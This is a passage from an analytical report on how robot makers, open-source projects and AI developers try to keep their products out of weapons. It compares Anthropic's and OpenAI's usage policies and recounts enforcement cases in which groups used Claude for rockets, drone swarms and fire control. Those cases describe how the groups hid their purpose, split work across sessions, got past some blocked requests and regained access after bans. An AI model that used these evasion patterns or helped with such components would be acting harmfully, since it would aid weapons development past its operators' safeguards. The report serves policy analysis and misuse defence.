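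The developer of a hosted AI model keeps control for longer than Nvidia does. It can read a suspicious conversation, ask the customer about it, and close the account before the project is finished. It loses that advantage once the customer has the finished code, which they can copy to any number of drones without using the model again.

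## Have robot makers and open-source projects kept their products out of weapons?

Robot makers and open-source programmers also lose most of their control once they hand over their products. Some have tried to keep their work out of weapons through pledges, sales terms and licences, and one researcher gave up a line of work entirely. These private bans are effective only to the extent that the people who impose them can withhold something from those who ignore them.

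### Six companies sign a pledge

In October 2022, six robotics companies published an open letter. ANYbotics' *General Purpose Robots Should Not Be Weaponized* reproduces it and lists the signatories: Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Boston Dynamics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics. Boston Dynamics, which makes the four-legged robot Spot, led the group. Unitree, a Chinese company, sells four-legged robots for far less than Spot.

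The companies promised not to weaponise their general-purpose robots or "the software we develop that enables advanced robotics", and not to support anyone else who did. They said they would review customers' plans "when possible" and look for technical features that might reduce the risk of weaponisation. They did not object to existing technologies that governments use for defence and law enforcement.

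The letter doesn't define "weaponize", set a penalty or name anyone to check compliance. It was mainly a response to a few people who had publicised makeshift attempts to arm robots they had bought. The promise about software was awkward for Open Robotics because it gives away ROS, a widely used collection of robot software, under licences that allow any use.

Boston Dynamics' sales contract gives it more power over its customers. The *Spot® Terms and Conditions of Sale* (2020), revised in December 2025, forbid customers from intentionally using the robot as a weapon, to enable a weapon, or to harm or intimidate a person or animal. A breach voids the warranty, ends the software licence automatically and lets the company disable some or all of the robot's functions. It also exposes the customer to claims for indirect losses that the contract otherwise excludes. American police forces must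 publish their own rules for using Spot before the first robot arrives, and those rules should cover weaponisation.

This wording is easier to apply than a ban on weapons alone, because it also covers using the robot to scare people. In 2021, the art collective MSCHF mounted a paintball gun on a Spot. Michael Perry, an executive at Boston Dynamics, told Digital Trends that the company often turned down sales that broke its rules. Perry had recently refused a "pretty lucrative" sale to a haunted house that wanted the robots to startle visitors. A ban on weapons alone would have allowed that sale, so the broader wording costs the company some harmless business.

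However, the company has to learn of a breach before it can act. It may read the robot's log data, but the terms mention only support requests and product improvement as reasons.

### Armed robots after the pledge

About a year after the letter, soldiers began arming Unitree's robots. Martina, in a Reuters investigation, and Kharon, a firm that researches companies' security risks, describe several cases.

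| Date | Who showed the armed robot | Model | Weapon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | US Marines, in an exercise | Go1 | Rocket launcher |
| May 2024 | Chinese army, in an exercise with Cambodia | B1 | Assault rifle |
| April 2025 | Chinese army, in a propaganda video | Go2 | Automatic rifle |
| July 2025 | A college in Chongqing, with a military training team | Two Unitree robots | A rifle on one, a rocket launcher on the other |

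Since 2024, the Chinese army has gone beyond demonstrations and fielded modified Go2s and another model, the Robot Wolf, across the major ground formations of its Western Theatre Command, according to Shiv Nadar University's *Quadrupedal Robots on the Roof of the World*.

Unitree stated in August 2025 that it had always been a civilian company and that third parties had made all the military modifications. Sun (2026), in *The Hidden System Turning Chinese Tech Companies into Military Suppliers*, concludes that Unitree "isn't really lying". Sun argues that Chinese tax breaks, official titles and sales to universities draw successful companies into military supply without anyone ordering them to.

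Even if other people fitted every gun, Unitree had also promised to review its customers' plans, and its record on that promise is much harder to defend. Nearly 30 Chinese universities bought its products over about five years. Kharon found that at least eight of Unitree's university customers held licences for classified defence research or manufacturing. One of them, North University of China, stated in procurement documents from December 2022, two months after the pledge, that its purchase was for "weapon science and technology". A supplier that asked about the purpose, or looked up the buyer's records, had a good chance of finding this out.

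Outsiders can't easily establish what Unitree knew. The company has said it doesn't sell to China's military, and it remains unclear how the army got Unitree's robots. Austin Wang, a researcher at the RAND Corporation, told Kharon that Chinese secrecy rules introduced in March 2025 would prevent the company from disclosing such details even if it had them.

The review was also impractical for a company like Unitree, which sold more than 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, about 50 a day, and whose Go2 starts at $1,600. Spot sells for about $75,000, enough to cover the cost of a long conversation with the buyer. A developer that sells cheap subscriptions to an AI model has much the same problem as Unitree, unless it can automate the conversation.

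Companies that never signed also supply armies. Ghost Robotics, an American firm, has shipped about 1,000 robot dogs, mostly to military and government customers for surveillance and search. The Star's *Dogs of war* (2025) describes rifle-carrying "wolf" robots that Chinese state television presented as replacements for soldiers in dangerous places. RUSI, a British defence institute, reports that in February 2026 a state-linked Chinese firm showed a robot dog built for export and armed with four anti-tank missiles at an arms fair. *These Robot Soldiers Are Getting Downright Terrifying* (Tangermann, 2026) reports that Foundation, a San Francisco company, has a $24 million Pentagon contract to develop humanoid robot soldiers.

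A company that didn't sign the 2022 letter may still prohibit weapons use. UBTECH, a Chinese robot maker, didn't sign, but its *Legal Statement* forbids using its product as a weapon or as an aid to one.

### DJI stops selling in two countries

DJI, the largest maker of consumer drones, went further than a pledge and gave up sales. In April 2022, two months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, BBC's *Chinese drone firm DJI pauses operations in Russia and Ukraine* reported that the company had committed not to sell or market products for military use, not to service products it had identified as being in military use, and not to customise products for soldiers or enable such changes.

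On 26 April, DJI suspended all business in Russia and Ukraine. Its formal statement gave a review of "compliance requirements" as the reason (Digital Imaging Reporter, *DJI Responds to Allegations of Its Tech in Ukraine Conflict*). Adam Lisberg, a spokesperson, was more direct, telling Fortune that DJI wanted "to help ensure no one uses our drones in combat" (Gordon, 2022).

AP's *DJI halts Russia, Ukraine business to prevent drone misuse* noted at the time that both armies were already thought to be using DJI drones, and both kept flying them afterwards. Suspending sales doesn't ground the drones that soldiers already have or stop a volunteer from buying one in a neighbouring country and driving it across the border. The ban on modifications did little to prevent reconnaissance, because an unmodified camera drone can already do it.

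DJI's suspension affected many civilians who bought openly from local dealers, including farmers and film-makers, but it did not stop most soldiers from getting the company's drones.

### ArduPilot and the raid on Russia's bombers

Open-source projects give their software away, so they have no sales to suspend. On 1 June 2025, Ukraine's security service used small drones to attack bombers at several Russian air bases, some of them thousands of kilometres from the front. 404 Media's *Ukraine's Massive Drone Attack Was Powered by Open Source Software* reports that the drones ran ArduPilot, a free autopilot program that also controls crop sprayers.

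Chatham House's *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web is a game-changer for modern drone warfare* (2025) explains that ArduPilot let the drones continue along their paths autonomously. The attackers supplied the part specific to weapons. Reports suggest that they trained AI on pictures of old Russian aircraft in museums so that it could direct the drones to the planes' weak spots. If so, the military purpose was visible in the pictures, which ArduPilot's developers had no reason to see.

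ArduPilot's developers are asked in the project's code of conduct not to knowingly help anyone weaponise systems that use the software. But its licence, the GNU General Public License, lets anyone run the software for any purpose, and requires people who pass on a modified version to share the source code.

The developers can therefore refuse to answer a weapon builder's questions or reject code written for a bomb release, but they can't take back a copy or stop anybody from starting a rival version with different rules. American export law also places few restrictions on published code. Not everyone behind the project objects to military use. 404 Media describes the project's original creators as in awe of the attack.

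### Joseph Redmon gives up computer vision

Joseph Redmon created YOLO, the family of object detectors that Šiktar and colleagues use on their rescue drone. The 2018 paper on its third version includes the question, "What are we going to do with these detectors now that we have them?" Clark (2018), in a newsletter on AI research, quotes the bleak joke that followed, that military funders had never done "anything horrible like killing lots of people with new technology".

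In February 2020, Redmon announced that he had stopped his computer vision research. Synced's *YOLO Creator Joseph Redmon Stopped CV Research Due to Ethical Concerns* (2020) attributes this to "military applications and privacy concerns". Within months, three other developers released a fourth version of YOLO, according to the programmer's blog elbruno (2020).

Redmon's decision ended his own work in the field, but the code and method remained available to both armies and rescue teams. A researcher has more influence before publication, but withholding the work keeps it from everyone.

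The US Army and other military programmes financed research into four-legged robots at American universities, which published their results. Ben Katz, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, described the motors of one such robot in a thesis, and within six months Chinese companies were selling copies. Katz told Martina that Unitree's popular Go series matched that robot's dimensions almost "to the millimeter". Yet none of the American robotics researchers Martina interviewed wanted to keep such work secret.

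Redmon later returned to computer vision, and Redmon's website describes work at the research institute Ai2 on AI for environmental and humanitarian groups. Redmon can choose the purpose of that work, but withdrawing from the field in 2020 could not control how others used YOLO.

### Can a licence forbid weapons?

A project could try to ban use in weapons through its licence, but the software would no longer be open source in the usual sense. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition, doesn't accept licences that restrict a program's use in a particular field, such as business, genetic research or war.

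One practical reason is that bans would accumulate, since a robot's software may combine dozens of free libraries. If one library forbade military use, another animal testing and a third oil exploration, anyone who built on all three would have to obey every ban and pass it on. An army's mountain rescue unit might have to replace its tracking library, even though the unit only looks for avalanche victims. Some combinations would be unlawful to distribute, because the GNU licence doesn't let people add their own restrictions.

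Developers who use "Responsible AI" licences accept these drawbacks. The licences allow people to use, change and share a model freely except for a list of forbidden uses, and anyone who passes on the model or an altered version must impose the same restrictions. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under such a licence in 2022.

Breaking such a condition can amount to copyright infringement. In 2008 an American appeals court held in *Jacobsen v. Katzer* that a developer of free model-railway software could enforce a licence's conditions this way. But that dispute was about attribution, and the copied files could be compared with the originals. To enforce a ban on weapons, a developer would have to find out what a user did in private, quite possibly in a foreign military laboratory. AI models pose a further problem because, as Klyman noted, copyright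 may not cover them at all.

### Llama and the Chinese army

Meta's use policy for its open-weight Llama models prohibits military use, weapons development, espionage and activities subject to US defence export controls. GZERO Media notes that some open-source advocates don't count Llama as open source because of these rules. Because the policy refers to export controls, it also relies on the government's definitions, so a developer writing tracking code for a gun sight might have to apply the "specially designed" test to know whether the policy permits using Llama.

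In June 2024, Chinese researchers published a paper on ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions they had built on an early Llama model. They saw future uses for it in strategic planning, training simulations and command decisions. The team included researchers from two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the Chinese army's main research body, according to a Reuters report in Daily Maverick (2024).

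This was a clear breach, unlike most of the drone cases, because the users belonged to an army and described the military purpose themselves. Meta called the use unauthorised, but Reuters pointed out that the company has limited ways to enforce its terms on a model that is already public. The breach became known only because the researchers wrote about their work, which people on a secret weapons project would have no reason to do.

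Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use* reports that Meta also argued that one outdated model was "irrelevant" when China was investing more than a trillion dollars in AI. Meta was probably right about ChatBIT, and Chinese developers now release strong models of their own, such as Kimi K3. But Meta's argument also suggests that the clause was never going to deny the Chinese army much.

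American arms makers with legal departments would have obeyed Meta's ban on military use of Llama. Xataka On's *China Is Using Meta’s AI Technology for Military Purposes* describes how Meta changed its position in November 2024, days after the Reuters report, and opened Llama to US agencies and contractors working on national security, including Lockheed Martin. The military rule now depends partly on who the user is. Meta still forbids the Chinese army to use Llama but has no better means of stopping it, and the American contractors who would have complied with the ban are now allowed to use the model.

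### What can a refusal to help achieve?

Defenders of pledges don't claim that pledges stop a determined army. In a post about its approach to ethics, Boston Dynamics concedes that its commitment is not enough by itself. The more modest benefit it describes is that its staff ask prospective customers what they want the robot for, explain the rules, and stay in touch after the sale.

A written rule also helps employees. If a customer asks an engineer for help with a gun mount, the engineer can point to the rule instead of arguing the case alone. Boston Dynamics' *Ethical Principles* go further than the 2022 letter and also rule out work with people who want to use the robots as "autonomous targeting systems". That covers a robot that only finds targets for someone else's weapon.

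The evidence for this defence is thin, partly because successful refusals are hard to see. Robots with rifles appear on television, but projects dropped because the manufacturer wouldn't help do not. The haunted house case shows that Boston Dynamics does turn down business, though it did so before the pledge and on the basis of its sales terms.

Requests from military users are better evidence. *China's War Wolves* (Singleton, Burnham and colleagues, 2026) reports that Chinese military institutions and the paramilitary police have published tenders for robot-dog support services through firms that include Unitree. The tenders don't prove that Unitree supplied those services. But the buyers evidently thought that a robot alone was not enough, so a manufacturer's refusal to service it would have caused them some difficulty, more if no other company could do the repairs.

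## What do AI developers' published policies forbid?

Boston Dynamics can ask each buyer what an expensive robot is for. Anthropic and OpenAI have far too many users to do that, so they rely more on published rules. New versions of both companies' usage policies took effect in November 2026. Both ban weapons work, but Anthropic names parts of a weapon that its ban covers, while OpenAI states its ban in one line and approves exceptions customer by customer.

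### How Anthropic's weapons ban grew

Anthropic's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2023), in force from 15 September 2023, forbade users to "design, market, help distribute or utilize" weapons or other systems designed to hurt or kill people. The ban was initially a single line in a list of illegal or heavily regulated goods and services, which also included drugs and sports betting.

By 2025, Anthropic's weapons ban had four parts. ConductAtlas, an independent service that tracks companies' terms, dates that version to 15 September 2025 in its *Anthropic Usage Policy*. ConductAtlas' *Universal Prohibition on Weapons Development* reproduces the weapons clause as it stood in March 2026. The current version, which has six parts, took effect on 12 November 2026.

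| | September 2023 | September 2025 | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systems that count, besides weapons and explosives | Those designed to harm or kill people | The same | Those designed to deliver "lethal or destructive force", including retrofitted hardware |
| Making weapons | Designing | Designing, producing, modifying | Also developing and testing |
| Using weapons | Yes | Not listed | Operating software or components for weapons |
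| Software and components | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Yes, including targeting, fire control and engagement |
| Arming drones | Not mentioned | Only as "weaponization and delivery processes" | Yes, along with vehicles and other unmanned or autonomous platforms |
| Trade | Marketing and distribution | Illegal acquisition, evading controls | Illegal acquisition, sale or transfer; evading licensing or export controls |

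Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update*, published on 8 October 2026, describes most of the changes as clarifications and explains that the company drew on misuse it had seen over the past year, including in weapons development.

"Clarification" is a fair word for a case like the Yemeni group's rocket, since all three versions forbade designing a weapon. It fits less obviously when a weapon builder wants only a tracker. Under the 2025 wording, a reviewer had to decide whether a program that follows a person in a video was itself a weapon or part of a "delivery process". Now the program only has to be a component for operating a weapon. The phrase "retrofitted hardware" similarly settles whether a camera drone with a grenade strapped to it counts as a weapon.

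The 2025 clause also didn't mention using a weapon. If a customer had connected Claude to a finished attack drone and let Claude steer it, a reviewer would have had to rely on another part of the policy to prohibit this.

*Claudes neue Usage Policy* (Cornelißen, 2026), a guide for German software teams, explains that even a clarification matters to businesses because once a rule is explicit, a customer or the company's own lawyers can hold the company to it.

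### What does "for" mean?

The key phrase in the new ban is software or components "for the testing or operation of weapons". The word "for" could refer to what the code can do, what its author designed it to do, or what this user plans to do with it.

If "for" meant "usable in", as in some export rules, the film-maker's tracker would break the rule. If it meant "specially designed for", the weapon builder could ask Claude for a general tracker, fit it to a bomb later, and claim that nobody had designed it for weapons.

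The most sensible reading is that the policy permits or forbids code according to what the user plans to do with it. Anthropic states that the policy focuses on how people use its products, and on this reading the film-maker may have the tracker but the weapon builder may not. But a reviewer then has to find out what the user is planning.

The policy doesn't define its three examples, and they help only a little in separating weapons software from generic code. "Fire control" is specific enough that few civilians would ask for it by name. "Engagement" in military use means carrying out an attack, but the word has many civilian meanings. "Targeting" is the hardest to apply, because civilian drone manuals call the person being followed the target.

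Anthropic's policy also doesn't specify what a user has to know. Suppose a freelancer writes a tracker for a client who turns out to make attack drones. The policy has no definition of knowledge like the one in the American export rules, so a reviewer has to decide how much the freelancer should have guessed.

Anthropic's public policy applies the same ban to every user, whether an engineer in a friendly country's defence ministry or a member of a militia. The exception is when Anthropic has negotiated a separate contract with the ministry.

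### OpenAI's single line

*OpenAI Quietly Deletes Ban on Using ChatGPT for “Military and Warfare”* (Biddle, 2024) reported that OpenAI's policies banned both "weapons development" and "military and warfare" until 10 January 2024. The second term was much broader than the first. It would have caused trouble even for an army that wanted help with something harmless, such as payroll.

In its changelog for that date, OpenAI said it had made its policies clearer and added guidance for particular services. It didn't mention that it had removed the military ban.

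OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, forbid "weapons development, procurement, or use". The ban covers conventional weapons as well as chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and explosive ones. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2025), which took effect on 29 October of that year, contain the same line.

The rule doesn't mention software, components or drones. Most reviewers would probably treat a tracker for an attack drone as weapons development, but the wording doesn't settle how far back from the weapon the ban extends, such as whether it covers a library that the weapon builder uses to read the camera. A short rule does leave a weapon builder less room to argue that some part of the work is allowed because a list omits it.

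OpenAI's rule is also broader than Anthropic's on purchases. It covers "procurement", which includes lawful buying, whereas Anthropic forbids only illegal purchases of ordinary weapons. Read literally, OpenAI's rule would bar a farmer from asking ChatGPT to compare shotguns. OpenAI may not intend this, but the farmer can't tell from the text.

OpenAI relies more than Anthropic on knowing the customer. It requires its own review and approval for national security, intelligence and law enforcement uses. The 2025 version of its policy didn't require this for law enforcement. OpenAI can also grant a partner an exception to certain other restrictions after reviewing the partner, the proposed use, the safeguards and the partner's commitments. Each exception covers only that partner and that use. The policy doesn't list which restrictions OpenAI may lift, but OpenAI has publicly said that its work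 for the Pentagon won't include directing autonomous weapons.

OpenAI once reviewed much more ordinary projects this way. According to its changelog, developers needed approval for their applications until October 2022 and had to register them until November 2022. OpenAI then replaced registration with automated and manual monitoring. It now asks about purpose in advance mainly when the customer or the use is sensitive.

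Other developers have chosen different tests. Google's AI principles of 2018 ruled out weapons and other technologies whose "principal purpose or implementation" was to injure people. This test protects the film-maker well because most people who want a person-follower have harmless reasons, but a weapon builder could benefit from the same presumption. Google dropped this commitment in February 2025. Meta's terms for Llama rely partly on American export controls.

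### Rules about following people

Besides the weapons ban, a program for following someone is affected by Anthropic's rule against tracking "a person or their property" without that person's consent. This rule covers location, movements, biometrics (measurements of the body, such as a face scan) and online activity. It applies to both live tracking and searches of previously collected data. Users also may not build or improve surveillance tools designed for these purposes.

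The policy permits tracking that people have agreed to, such as by an app they have opted into. It also permits aggregated or anonymised analysis, authorised security research and journalism, provided nobody uses them for a forbidden purpose.

"Battlefield management" appears in the same clause, as an example of tracking people without consent. The policy doesn't define the term, which armies use for software that shows commanders where forces are and helps direct them. In 2023, Anthropic listed it in its rules for businesses, next to facial recognition and predictive policing. It is now in the part of the policy that applies to every user.

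The placement is awkward because a map of enemy tanks tracks an army's equipment, and it is debatable whether a tank is the property of a person who could consent. But Anthropic named the activity, so a reviewer could reasonably forbid the map without resolving that question.

OpenAI's privacy rules focus on particular techniques. They forbid monitoring people's "private or sensitive information" without authorisation and facial recognition databases without consent. They also forbid "real-time remote biometric identification in public spaces", with no exception for consent.

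One of the rescue drones described earlier compares the faces it detects with a photograph of the missing person, which could violate both policies. If a lost hiker has phoned for help and sent the photograph, that satisfies Anthropic's consent rule, but OpenAI's ban on live biometric identification could still apply, depending on whether a mountainside counts as a public space. If the hiker is unconscious and a relative raised the alarm, the hiker hasn't consented, and Anthropic's list of permitted uses doesn't include emergencies.

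Anthropic evidently doesn't want to block search and rescue, since it and Andon Labs named it among the good uses of person-finding drones. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed American law enforcement organisations to analyse data to find missing people, but the current policy has no such exception. A sensible reviewer would let the search go ahead, but a filter that applied the text literally might block it.

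### When Claude moves the machine

In its new policy, Anthropic accepts that customers will let Claude control drones and robots. The policy adds safety rules for "High-risk Physical Actions", which apply when hardware acts on the model's output without human approval and could hurt someone.

The first of six categories covers vehicles, aircraft, drones and mobile robots that move where people may be present. Another includes machinery that could drop a load on a person nearby, which could cover a parcel drone. A third includes equipment that releases hazardous chemicals, which might cover a crop-spraying drone.

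The customer has to meet these conditions:

- A qualified person can watch the machine and stop it at any time.
- The machine stops or stays in a safe state when that person intervenes, or when it loses its connection to Anthropic's service.
- The machine, or a separate controller, enforces any safety limits whatever the model tells it to do.

Suppose Claude directs a drone over a farm and the drone's autopilot has a speed limit of 5 metres per second. If Claude orders 12, the drone flies at 5. If the connection to Claude fails, the drone hovers or lands.

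The rules fit cases where a model controls a machine live, but models mostly help with drones by writing code beforehand. Anthropic exempts code, waypoints and commands that a qualified person reviews before a machine carries them out. A qualified engineer who checks Claude's tracking program before loading it onto a drone therefore doesn't have to meet the three conditions.

It is less certain that the exemption covers a film-maker who can't read code. The policy describes a qualified person as someone with the training or experience to evaluate the output in that field. An experienced drone pilot can judge how the aircraft flies but may not spot an error in the program. If the exemption doesn't apply, the film-maker has to work out what "loses its connection" means for a drone that never connects to Claude in flight.

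Another exemption covers consumer devices whose worst possible effect is discomfort or inconvenience. A drone with spinning propellers probably doesn't qualify.

OpenAI has no separate rules for machines. Its closest rule requires human review when a customer automates high-stakes actions in sensitive areas, including actions that materially affect someone's safety. Nobody can review each command to a drone that adjusts its motors many times a second, so Anthropic's requirement that someone be able to stop the machine is more practical.

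These safety rules are also the closest either policy comes to giving examples of permitted robotics work. They show that Anthropic doesn't consider a flying or driving machine suspicious in itself. Neither company lists person-following, object detection or landing on a moving vehicle as allowed.

### The film-maker's program

The table applies both policies to the same person-following program, requested for different reasons.

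| Reason for the request | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Filming a cyclist who has agreed | Permits it, perhaps with the safety conditions | Permits it |
| Following a stranger | Forbids it as tracking without consent | Probably forbids it, if the stranger's movements count as private or sensitive information |
| Steering an attack drone | Forbids it as a component for a weapon | Forbids it, if "weapons development" extends to a tracker |
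| No reason given | Doesn't state what a reviewer should assume | Doesn't state what a reviewer should assume |

A reviewer who knows the facts can decide the first three cases fairly well from Anthropic's wording. The last row is the most common problem for a filter, because most people don't tell an AI model why they want code, and neither policy requires them to. A developer could assume that an unexplained request is innocent, ask a question, or refuse. Both policies allow all three, so the film-maker can't predict which will happen.

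Luis Wenus's game is hard to classify even when its purpose is known. The drone flew at people at full speed but carried no explosive. It was arguably not designed to deliver lethal or destructive force, so Anthropic's weapons ban may not cover it. Another clause forbids facilitating "any act of violence or intimidation" against people, animals or property. Boston Dynamics turned down the haunted house under similar wording. A reviewer would have to decide whether chasing consenting players counts as intimidation.

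### The vehicle detector

A town council might run a vehicle detector on aerial images to count parked cars. Anthropic expressly permits aggregated analysis, and OpenAI's policy does not seem to forbid this use.

A debt collector might instead use the same detector to search last month's pictures for one person's car. The wording of Anthropic's tracking ban forbids this because it covers property and previously collected data. Under OpenAI's policy, the answer again depends on whether a car's location is private information.

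A detector's training images can mislead a reviewer about its purpose. Training on tanks is normally a strong sign of military work, but a journalist who counts destroyed tanks in satellite images also needs a detector that recognises them. Counting wrecks doesn't involve operating a weapon, and Anthropic exempts journalism from its surveillance rules, so a filter that blocked every detector trained on tanks would block work the policy allows.

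An artillery unit that uses the same detector to choose what to shell is engaged in "targeting", which Anthropic forbids. Anthropic's weapons ban applies less clearly to a headquarters that wants only a map of tank positions and has no direct link to any gun, and a reviewer would have to rely on the term "battlefield management". OpenAI would require approval for either use because the purpose is national security, and the shelling would also need an exception to OpenAI's weapons ban.

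A company might plan from the start to sell the same detector to councils and artillery units. Documents showing that plan can help release the software from the "specially designed" test in American export law, but they would count against the company under Anthropic's policy because they show that it is developing a component for targeting. Legal advice about exports is therefore a poor guide to what the company may ask Claude to write.

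The American control on geospatial software depended on how a program trained its neural network, regardless of who meant to use it. The training method is irrelevant under Anthropic's policy, which depends almost entirely on use.

### Drones that catch other drones

Neither policy treats defence against drones separately. A missile that shoots down an attack drone over a city is still a weapon, and both policies forbid users to develop one.

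A drone that catches other drones in a net is harder to classify. Anthropic's ban covers weapons and systems designed to deliver "lethal or destructive force". A net drone that lowers its target to the ground undamaged arguably uses neither kind of force, but one that makes its target crash destroys property.

Other parts of the policies also cause difficulties because the intruding drone is somebody else's property. On a literal reading, Anthropic's surveillance clause forbids an airport from tracking it without the owner's consent. OpenAI bans the "destruction, compromise, or breach" of another person's system or property, and catching a drone in a net could well violate that rule.

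It is very unlikely that either company meant to stop airports from protecting their runways. Anthropic's clause seems to have been written with spies and stalkers in mind, and OpenAI's appears beside a ban on cyber-attacks. But an engineer who wants to build a net drone would have to rely on the reviewer to interpret the clauses that way.

### Who can ask for access?

OpenAI says users can appeal if they think it has enforced its policy by mistake, but the policy gives no deadline for an answer. Anthropic's policy does not describe an appeal procedure, and refers readers to a support centre for more about its safeguards.

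Anthropic lets users in certain fields apply for adjusted safeguards, and its policy lists two programmes for this, the Cyber Verification Program and the Life Sciences Verification Program. Approval changes what Anthropic's filters block, whereas an OpenAI exception exempts one partner from part of the policy itself.

The policy lists no such programme for drones or robotics, so an engineer whose tracking code triggers a weapons filter has no published way to prove that the work is civilian.

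Cybersecurity work is easier to verify than weapons work because Anthropic's policy describes what is permitted. Users may test systems they own or have the owner's authorisation to test, and an applicant can show a contract as evidence. The weapons clause describes no permitted work, so there is nothing an arms maker could prove that would bring its project within the public rules.

A robotics programme would instead have to verify that the applicant isn't building a weapon. A drone delivery company could show its aviation permits and its customers, and a mountain rescue team could show who runs it. A student with a second-hand drone might have no documents, and would remain subject to the ordinary filters even if the project was harmless.

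## What has enforcement of these policies caught, missed and blocked?

Whether the student's harmless project gets through depends on how well the ordinary filters distinguish robotics from weapons work. Much of the public evidence comes from Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), the September threat report that describes the Yemeni rocket group and the Russian swarm team. It covers six conventional-weapons cases, and in each, Anthropic banned the accounts it linked to the people involved.

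The company chose the cases in its report, which it calls notable and novel, not typical. It doesn't disclose how many suspected weapons projects it investigated or how many it thinks it missed. The cases show what its staff can recognise, but not what share of weapons work goes unnoticed.

The count of six also depends on how Anthropic sorted its cases. Outside the weapons section, the report describes an Iran-linked user who had Claude compile targeting recommendations against US naval forces, and a Russian espionage group that stole the complete development kit for a drone's vision system. All the weapons cases involved the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and none involved the more capable Fable or Mythos models. Stricter safeguards on those models may have deterred weapon builders, or some may be using them without Anthropic noticing.

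### The rocket group in Yemen

The Yemeni group used Claude Code, a tool that writes and tests programs in a user's files, in place of software engineers. The group was working on a guided rocket that homes in on its target at the end of its flight, a ballistic missile meant to fly more than 2,000 km, and a family of missiles that included a hypersonic glider.

Much of the software had a civilian counterpart. The group started from an open-source autopilot and had Claude write code for position estimation and control, which are also two of the five stages in a filming drone. The group ran several copies of Claude at once, with one writing code, another doing research and a third reviewing the code.

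Anthropic doesn't say what first drew its attention. The code for estimating a position would have revealed little about its purpose, but a homing rocket, a 2,000 km missile and a question about why a test launch had failed are very hard to explain as civilian work. In all four cases where people developed weapons software, they hid their purpose and split their work across many sessions.

The safeguards blocked many of the group's requests, but not all. This is the only one of the six cases in which Anthropic reports blocked requests, and it gives no number. A percentage would be a weak measure of how well the safeguards worked, because a group that has nine out of ten requests blocked may still get what it needs from the tenth. A better measure is whether the group could build a working system from the answers it received.

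Anthropic has no evidence that the group has fielded a working weapon, though it could see only part of the programme. It has evidence that, before the ban, the group had built simulation tools that run offline, without Claude or commercial engineering software. The ban stopped the group from using Claude to write code, but the group can still test its designs with them.

### The Russian drone swarm

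The Russian freelancers opened their accounts between late 2025 and early 2026 and began the swarm project in mid-May. They claimed to have money from several state bodies, including the Advanced Research Foundation, but Anthropic couldn't verify this. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) likens the foundation to DARPA, the American defence research agency. Anthropic considers the freelancers a small team that took on civilian and military jobs, not an arm of the Russian state.

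They tested the software in simulation and loaded some of it onto real circuit boards. Several parts of the system would have looked ordinary in a different project.

| Part of the system | Civilian counterpart | What made this one military |
|---|---|---|
| Coordination between drones | Rescue drones that divide up a search area | Nothing in the function itself |
| Steering by camera | Landing on a moving vehicle | It also gave the order to detonate |
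| Vision model | Counting vehicles in aerial pictures | Combat footage, and the labels "enemy" and "friendly" |
| Onboard language model | A survey drone that decides whether to keep observing or return | A further option, to attack |
| Finding a drone's operator | Airport security | It looked for opposing drone operators |

The vision model is the clearest example of a visible boundary between generic code and weapons software. The team trained it on footage of fighting in Ukraine and sorted what it detected into "enemy" and "friendly", with Russian equipment labelled as friendly. A vision system for a wildlife survey or a car park would not need those labels. The training method reveals much less, because an ordinary vision project could use the same one. The training code alone, without the pictures or the list of labels, would give a filter little evidence of military use.

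The team also repeatedly used one point in Donetsk Oblast, in eastern Ukraine, as its demonstration target. Anyone who looks up the coordinates on a map can see that they are in a war zone, but a text filter processes them only as two numbers.

Of the nine accounts that Anthropic tied to the team, eight contained only ordinary freelance work. A reviewer who judged each account by its contents would have banned only the ninth. Anthropic instead bans every account it can link to the people behind a weapons project. This makes sense, because a team could otherwise move its work to another account. But it means that eight accounts broke the weapons rule only through their connection to the team. A freelancer who shares an office, a payment card or a client with a weapon builder could be banned for the same reason, and might have trouble proving that the connection was innocent.

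The report mentions no requests that the safeguards blocked in this case. Claude Code had saved the programs in the team's own files, so the ban ended Claude's help but could not remove the code.

### Specifications, targets and purchases

None of the other four cases involves flight software. Two concern other kinds of weapons software, and two involve no weapons software at all.

The person who posed as a US defence manufacturer produced mostly documents. Besides the fire control specification for the anti-torpedo system, Claude helped write a technical proposal of more than 200 pages and a briefing on comparable American systems. It also played a hostile expert who criticised each draft, and wrote parts of the fire control software. Anti-torpedo fire control has no obvious civilian use, which made the purpose clear, but a filter that checked only code would have missed most of the work.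 Anthropic banned the account but couldn't tie it to a particular organisation.

Another user in China built a program of about 16 modules for jamming radars and suppressing air defences. It ranked an opponent's radars and missile sites in the order to suppress them, a step beyond the textbook physics of radar range that civilian air traffic planners also need. Midway through the project, the user changed the default scenario to 12 targets in Taiwan, including air bases and a command bunker. Account details and content flagged by the safeguards linked the user to Chinese research institutions, among them the Academy of Military Sciences, whose researchers had also worked on ChatBIT.

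The user also ran a separate AI model on an internal network and had connected it to the program. After the ban, the program could still use that model, though not Claude.

In the second Russian case, a self-described procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau used Claude to find suppliers, request quotes and draft tenders. The items included German magnetometers, which measure magnetic fields, and oxygen systems for air crews. One contract was for a hospital, but its customer was a unit of the Russian National Guard. Anthropic concedes that such work is hard to detect because the requests "seem individually mundane". The user's briefings to a director showed that the aim was to get round European trade controls. Anthropic banned the account and began watching for attempts to open new ones. For some orders, it couldn't confirm that the final customer had any link to the Russian state or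 its arms industry.

The last case is the furthest from weapons software. A defence intelligence writer in China, who claimed to lead a team of three, used Claude to collect public information about foreign microwave weapons and their suppliers. A journalist might ask many of the same questions, but this user wanted to work out how one weapon was built and how to counter it, and wrote restricted briefings for senior Chinese leaders. Anthropic banned the account but couldn't take back the reports the user had already written.

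Enforcement caught bad code in only some of these cases. In the procurement and intelligence cases, the offence depended on the customer and the purpose, which are also the criteria for end-use controls in export law.

### What a ban leaves behind

A banned user may also come back. Anthropic describes a biological case from May 2026 in which it banned the operator of a platform that let virus researchers use Claude from countries where the company doesn't offer it. The operator regained access within days. The platform later sent sensitive questions to other companies' more permissive models.

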